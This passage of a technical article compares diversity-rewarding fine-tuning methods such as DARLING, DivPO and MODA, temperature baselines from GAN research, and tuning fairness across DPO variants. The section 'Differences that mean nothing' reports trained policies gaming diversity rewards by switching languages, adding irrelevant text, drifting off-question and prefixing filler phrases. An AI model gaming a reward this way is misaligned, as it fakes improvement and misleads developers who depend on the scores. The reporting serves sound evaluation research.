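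When Lanchantin and colleagues had the original model turn each set of words into a full paragraph, the advantage shrank. At ρ = 30%, the paragraphs had 15% more unique words than those based on DPO's lists, and their reward score was 2% lower. The same reward model had selected the training pairs, so the true loss of quality could be larger. In Li and colleagues' comparison, DivPO gave 4.34 distinct answers, twice as many as GRPO, but its win rate was lower, at 43.5%.

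### One policy with numbered roles

A policy trained with DARLING or DivPO still produces each answer independently. If six ideas are equally likely, six samples will contain only about four of them on average. Giving each sample a different instruction could let the policy cover all six.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method of this kind, MODA. During training, MODA adds "You are role 1" to the prompt for one answer, "You are role 2" for the next, and so on up to six. The numbers have no meaning at first, so the policy has to learn how the roles should differ. Each answer's diversity reward is the distance between its embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and the closest embedding among the other five answers. Using the closest answer prevents a single outlier from making a repetitive group look varied.

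Only sufficiently good answers receive the diversity reward. Before training, a reward model scores five answers from the original model to each prompt, which sets the threshold:

threshold = lowest score + α(highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. Every answer also receives a quality reward, and penalties if it is too long, switches language, or mentions its role. After training, users can request several roles to get varied answers, or leave out the role to get a single ordinary answer.

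The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B that answer without reasoning first. Distance is the average embedding distance between answers to the same open-ended prompt, and accuracy is the average across seven standard ability tests.

| Training | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 62.9% |
| DARLING | 0.203 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2% |
| MODA | 0.482 | 73.2% |

The distance measure favours MODA, whose reward is also based on embedding distance. More than four-fifths of MODA's gain in accuracy over the original model came from two multiple-choice tests, so the model did not improve evenly across tests.

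MODA's effect on quality varied across creative tasks. On NoveltyBench, it raised the quality score from 4.58 to 5.47. When the model proposed scientific hypotheses, distance rose from 0.144 to 0.547 while quality fell from 4.03 to 3.80. When it proposed new research papers, distance barely rose and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. Quality fell most when the model reasoned before answering, dropping from 4.90 to 3.39 on NoveltyBench as distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800.

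The role numbers may add little variety. In separate, shorter runs, a model trained with the same role for every answer reached a distance of 0.239, compared with 0.257 for the full method. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from scoring answers as a group. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives some support for assigning modes explicitly. It fine-tuned separate models for different modes before reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, they then matched ordinary training with a single attempt and did better with two or more.

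### How much variety is right

A discriminator that judges groups compares generated groups with real ones, so it could also detect generated images that were more varied than the real data. DARLING, DivPO and MODA have no such limit on variety, and among equally good answers they always favour those that differ more.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and seven of eight sampled answers are "Paris" while one is "Lyon". Under DARLING's rule, each "Paris" has a diversity of 1/7 and "Lyon" has a diversity of 1, so "Paris" earns more only if the reward model gives it more than seven times the score of "Lyon". MODA's users can avoid this problem by leaving out the role number for factual questions, but they have to know which questions are factual.

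A packed discriminator for text could learn the right amount of variety from human answers. It would need several human answers to each prompt, but most preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt.

### Differences that mean nothing

Policies have exploited these measures in the developers' own tests. Li and colleagues tried replacing DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the policy earned this reward by switching languages or by adding reflections on the problem's difficulty after its final answer. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, below GRPO's 23.4%. On ordinary prompts, it gave 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 when the reward used the classifier.

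Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't solve the problem if the policy can ignore quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports what happened when training used the diversity reward alone or added it to the quality reward without a threshold. The accuracy figures are for answers given with role numbers:

| Training | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 56.6% |
| MODA | 0.257 | 71.6% |
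| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 0.204 | 68.0% |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 0.976 | 5.7% |
| Diversity alone | 0.993 | 10.7% |

The models with the highest diversity scores had almost stopped answering correctly. A separate classifier trained to recognize different answers also scored those models highest, so the failure showed up only in the accuracy tests. Adding the quality and diversity rewards isn't always harmful. Li and colleagues got 5.23 distinct answers by adding them after putting them on the same scale, compared with 5.49 by multiplying them.

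Some of the variety produced by the complete methods is also doubtful. When MODA's model reasoned before answering, its answers to the same open-ended prompt had an average distance of 0.909. In the *Artificial Hivemind* study, random pairs of answers to different prompts had distances of about 0.8 to 0.9. The two studies may not have used the same embeddings, but a figure this high suggests that many answers had drifted from the question.

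Individual examples show the same pattern. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MODA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight", and *The Night Fire* and *The Night Tiger* are doubtful choices for such a list.

In one of DARLING's examples, a user asked for the name of one shop to buy a leather wallet from, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggested three different shops in four answers, each with a long justification. Li and colleagues count the two answers that named the same shop as meaningfully different because their reasons differed, even though the user had asked for no reasons.

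MODA's threshold and penalties prevent cruder reward hacking, but they depend on the reward model's scores. When *Forty Shades of Blue* applied the method to another model, GLM-4-9B, the penalty for switching languages had to be much stronger. The policy also learned to open its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model", which did not lower the reward model's scores. The policy's quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70, and deleting the phrases raised it only to 3.30.

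## Comparing methods fairly

A new training method can seem better than an old one because its developers sampled from the model more cautiously, or because they tried more settings before picking the best. In 2017 and 2018, two groups showed that both problems had affected comparisons between GANs. Researchers comparing preference fine-tuning methods need to check for the same problems, since tuned models also trade variety for quality and depend heavily on their training settings.

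### Temperature as a rival to text GANs

A text GAN trains a language model against a discriminator. Because text is discrete, most text GANs use reinforcement learning with the discriminator's score as the reward, so they are closely related to RLHF. Several groups reported that their GANs wrote better sentences than ordinary language models. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) compared these GANs with ordinary language models sampled at a lower temperature, which also improves sentences but requires no extra training.

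Dividing a language model's token scores by a temperature T before the softmax step has the same effect as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Here is the effect on three tokens:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

As the temperature T approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Caccia and colleagues' news model produced incoherent strings of words at a temperature of 2 and grammatical but rather senseless sentences at 1. At 0.7 the sentences were plausible, and at 0 the model wrote the same line about a company's share price every time.

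One popular test used artificial text from a small network with random weights, so researchers could compute the exact probability of any generated sequence under that network. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. SeqGAN, RankGAN and LeakGAN are text GANs.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Language model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
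| Language model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Language model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The language model came last at its normal temperature but beat every GAN at a temperature of 0.4. A model that repeated a single sequence got the highest score, so the test did not measure variety.

Measuring variety as well doesn't settle the matter if each model gets only one point on the chart. On news sentences, Caccia and colleagues compared the models on Self-BLEU and on BLEU, which measures overlap with real text:

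| Model | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Language model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The language model beats LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN's output is more varied than the language model's but much lower in quality, so these figures can't rank the two. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety, which let them compare quality at the same level of variety. The language model had higher quality than the GANs trained by reinforcement learning at every level, and the result held when they replaced BLEU with scores from other language models. Tuning effort can't explain the language model's advantage, because they ran 300 trials for their own GAN, which combined features from several published ones, and only 50 for the language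 model.

The generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best GANs started from an ordinary language model and used a low learning rate, so they stayed close to that model. Much of their apparent progress was probably equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature, which takes less compute.

*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) offered a partial reply. Its model, ScratchGAN, started from random weights and learned only from a discriminator, which gave a reward for every word. Large batches and a regularized discriminator kept training stable across 50 random seeds. ScratchGAN did slightly better than an ordinary language model on a text version of FID, including when the researchers varied the temperature, but they had also used that measure to choose their models. Other scores suggested that the ordinary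 model was more varied. The ordinary model's perplexity on news text was 42, compared with 154 for ScratchGAN, although perplexity favours a model trained to minimize it. Adversarial training could roughly match maximum likelihood on some measures but offered no clear advantage.

### BigGAN's truncation trick

Image generators have a similar control. BigGAN's input is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the truncation trick redraws any number that falls too far from zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the standard deviation of each number drops from 1 to 0.28. Individual images then look better but vary less. Brock and colleagues reported these scores for BigGAN at 128 by 128 pixels:

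| Truncation setting | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 8.7 |
| Best FID | 126.5 | 7.7 |
| Inception score equal to that of real images | 166.3 | 9.6 |
| Highest Inception score | 206 | 25 |

Truncation more than doubled BigGAN's Inception score without any further training. BigGAN receives the class of object to draw, and for such generators the Inception score doesn't penalize a lack of variety within a class. FID does, which is why it became so much worse at the strongest truncation. A rival model with an Inception score of 150 would look far better than BigGAN without truncation and worse than BigGAN with it. Brock and colleagues therefore compared their models with earlier ones at several truncation levels.

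Truncation doesn't work on every GAN, because the generator may never have learned to handle truncated inputs. In the BigGAN paper, only 16% of models trained without a smoothing penalty could use truncation without producing artifacts. Adding a penalty that made the generator smoother raised the share to 60%.

### Does preference fine-tuning only lower the temperature?

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared Llama-3-8B before and after tuning, at default settings, and reports that the original model was 3.15 times as diverse, while the tuned one scored 5.95 times as high for quality. Both results could lie on the same curve of diversity against quality, because the tuned model might be sampling from the original distribution at a lower temperature.

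Temperature changes how far apart the token probabilities are at any position in the text, but it never changes their order. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it would start with "Sorry" only 16% of the time. Raising the temperature brings the two probabilities closer together but can't make "Sorry" the more likely opening, whereas preference fine-tuning can.

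Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, tested several methods on LLaMA-7B at two temperatures. All of them started from the same supervised model. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training. Best-of-16 is best-of-n sampling from the supervised model. The table shows how often each model accepted harmful requests from two datasets that it had not trained on:

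| Method | BeaverTails, T = 0.1 | BeaverTails, T = 1 | DataAdvisor, T = 0.1 | DataAdvisor, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 57.9% | 58.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 54.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 39.0% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 31.2% | 28.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 18.0% | 17.9% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 12.6% | 11.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

A tenfold change in temperature made almost no difference to the supervised model, while DPO reduced that model's acceptance rate on DataAdvisor from about 91% to 2%. The DPO model's answers at a temperature of 1 very probably vary more than the supervised model's at 0.1, so a loss of variety can't explain the improvement. The DPO model's false refusal rate never exceeded 2.2%, so it didn't improve by refusing everything.

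The comparison favours preference training in one respect, because the preference methods also trained on safety data, while the supervised model trained only on general instructions. Some of the improvement must come from that data. But DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO all used the same data and their results differed widely, so the method mattered too.

Mathematics provides a second kind of evidence. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) reports that DPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 75.8% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems. Lowering the temperature could not have produced that gain, because Li always picked the most probable token, which means every model was already at a temperature of zero. Part of the gain may have come from giving answers in the format that the marking software expected, but that is still a change in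 how the model responds to an instruction.

Text GANs added less than preference tuning does because their discriminators rewarded resemblance to text the language model had already learned from. Preference data adds information about which answers people want, and the starting model may give those answers a low probability. Some tuning looks more like the GAN case. For example, when RLVR raises single-attempt accuracy but lowers pass@256, much of the gain may come from sharpening, which raises the probability of answers the model could already produce.

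### Can a higher temperature restore lost variety?

Raising the temperature seems the obvious remedy if tuning has made some answers too common. Suppose the choice between two jokes depends on one token, and tuning at β = 0.1 has raised the first joke's share from 60% to 98.3%, as in the earlier calculation. A temperature of 10 would restore the 60% exactly, because it raises the tuned odds of 1.5¹⁰ to the power 1/10, which returns them to 1.5.

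But the temperature also applies to the tokens that spell out the joke. Suppose this takes another 50 tokens, and at each step the right token has a probability of 99.9% while 1,000 wrong ones share the remaining 0.1% equally.

| Temperature | Chance of choosing the second joke | Chance of spelling out a joke without a wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 11.6% | Practically zero |

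Raising the temperature can make text incoherent long before a rare answer becomes common. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) found this pattern in translation and summarization. They sampled from LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5, before and after tuning, at temperatures from 0 to 2. Variety generally rose with temperature, while quality stayed fairly stable up to 1 and fell sharply above it. We can't tell from their results whether tuning improved the trade-off between variety and quality, because they used plain prompts without the formatting that tuned models are trained on, and the tuned Qwen model did worse than the original. Their results on the effect of temperature within each model are more reliable.

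Developers can prevent much of the damage by discarding improbable tokens. The min-p method removes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction at one tenth, min-p would remove every wrong token in the example at a temperature of either 2 or 4. The second joke would have a probability of 11.6% at the lower temperature and 27% at the higher one. Slocum and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 4 with this cutoff, but only up to 1.5 without truncation. Truncation may partly explain why their separate entropy weighting beat plain temperature sampling in every plot but didn't always beat the refined versions.

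Real errors are often more probable than the wrong tokens in the example. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) describe a problem about the cost of sports clothes in which the model's next token could be 20, which leads to the right answer, or 30, which leads to a wrong one. A cutoff based on probability can't distinguish a plausible wrong number from a good second joke. On mathematics problems, the researchers found that common truncation methods mostly followed the same curve of accuracy against variety, and none was clearly better.

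Their own method does better by sampling differently at different positions. They replaced individual tokens in correct solutions, let the model finish each one, and recorded which replacements led to wrong answers. They then trained a small classifier to recognize the risky positions from the model's internal state. During sampling, the model takes the most probable token at those positions and uses a high temperature elsewhere. This improved the trade-off on all three sets of problems, mostly at temperatures above 0.5.

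Sumita and colleagues also combined the lower layers of the tuned network with the upper layers of the original, without further training. In most settings, these hybrids offered a better trade-off than temperature sampling. Developers whose new training method beats the tuned model's temperature curve should therefore also check whether it beats alternatives like these hybrids, which need no further training.

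Janiak and colleagues conclude that changing the temperature can partly offset the effect of tuning on variety. Their evidence is limited, since they compared only temperatures of 0.1 and 1. Variety was higher at 1 for every method, which shows how much variety a low temperature removes. Restoring the variety that tuning removed would require a temperature above 1, where other experiments found that quality suffers.

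### Equal tuning budgets for GANs

The other correction from GAN research concerned how many settings were tried for each method. If a method's FID across settings follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 5 settings will average about 38, and the best of 100 about 25. Two developers testing the same algorithm could therefore report scores about 13 points apart if one tried 100 settings and the other tried 5.

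Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, removed this advantage. They compared seven GAN losses using nearly identical networks, with 100 randomly chosen settings for each loss on each of four datasets. They then retrained the best model 50 times from different random weights and averaged the results, leaving out failed runs. These are the average FIDs for five of the losses, where lower is better:

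| GAN | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, non-saturating loss | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the non-saturating loss from 2014. With enough tuning, most variants could reach similar scores, and a supposedly worse GAN could beat a better one if it had a larger computing budget. They concluded that many reported improvements may have come from extra computation and tuning.

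Some differences remained. The Wasserstein GAN had a lower FID than the original on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. Its gradient-penalty version had nearly half the original's FID on faces but three times the original's FID on digits. A developer working on one kind of image could still gain a lot from choosing the right loss, but could not rely on a published ranking to choose it. The study used only one modest architecture, and Lucic and colleagues warned that the differences might be larger with larger networks.

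### Tuning DPO and its rivals

The same problem can arise with DPO because it is sensitive to its settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and β on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared answers using Elo, a rating system based on wins and losses. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings in one grid were 295 points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the supervised model was only 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point.

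A new method could appear to beat DPO convincingly just because its developers tuned it but ran DPO with poor settings. Copying DPO's settings from an earlier paper doesn't solve this. Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or preference datasets.

The choice of test also affects which learning rate looks best. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for standard ability tests was five times the best one for chat. Validation loss was a poor guide to either. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave a chat score that was, on average, 62% of the way from the best score to the worst.

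Li's study comes closest to a GAN-style comparison of the losses. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K. None of the variants was significantly better than ordinary DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li explicitly likens this result to the findings of Lucic and colleagues.

The parallel is weaker than it looks, because Lucic and colleagues searched for good settings for every GAN, whereas Li gave the methods shared, fixed settings. Sharing settings can be unfair when the same parameter has a different effect in each method. DPO multiplies β by a log-ratio for the whole answer. SimPO multiplies it by the average log-probability per token, then subtracts a target margin γ. With Li's values of β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the preferred answer reaches the margin only when its average is 5 nats higher than the other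 answer's. The geometric mean of its token probabilities must then be about 148 times the other answer's. SimPO's poor result may be due more to these values than to its loss.

The lack of significant winners is also only weak evidence that the variants are equal. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO (p = 0.013). That would normally count as significant, but it missed the much stricter threshold Li set to account for 19 comparisons. Five runs per variant may have been too few to confirm a real difference of this size.

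Larger models changed the ranking. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for the main methods, with a form of GRPO representing reinforcement learning on fresh samples:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
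| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO went from last among the tuned models to first. The low scores at 3 billion parameters mostly reflect formatting, since more lenient marking raised the starting model's score from 10.7% to 62.9%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five methods that Li compared on both tests differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on a harder mathematics test, so the choice of method mattered mainly on problems like those in training. None of these accuracy tests measured variety.

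At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, more than any gain from changing the DPO loss, but at 0.5 billion it was slightly behind DPO. In Janiak and colleagues' tests, PPO and DPO were the two safest methods. DPO's answers were more factual on unfamiliar prompts, while PPO's were more concise. For PPO, they tuned only the KL penalty, so these differences may disappear when the methods are tuned equally.

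Even when both methods are well tuned, a comparison can depend on the sampling temperature. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) found that lowering the temperature improved DPO's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts but reduced PPO's. The paper suggests that PPO did worse because it had trained on samples drawn at a temperature of 1. A comparison at a single temperature could favour either method, so both need to be tested across the full range of temperatures.

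An equal search for every method would take a lot of compute. Mahadik and colleagues used about 11,800 GPU-hours on DPO alone, across eight models, and at that rate 20 variants would take nearly 240,000. They also found that the settings could often be usefully ranked after the first 20% to 30% of a run, so developers could stop the weaker runs early and give each method the same, smaller compute budget.
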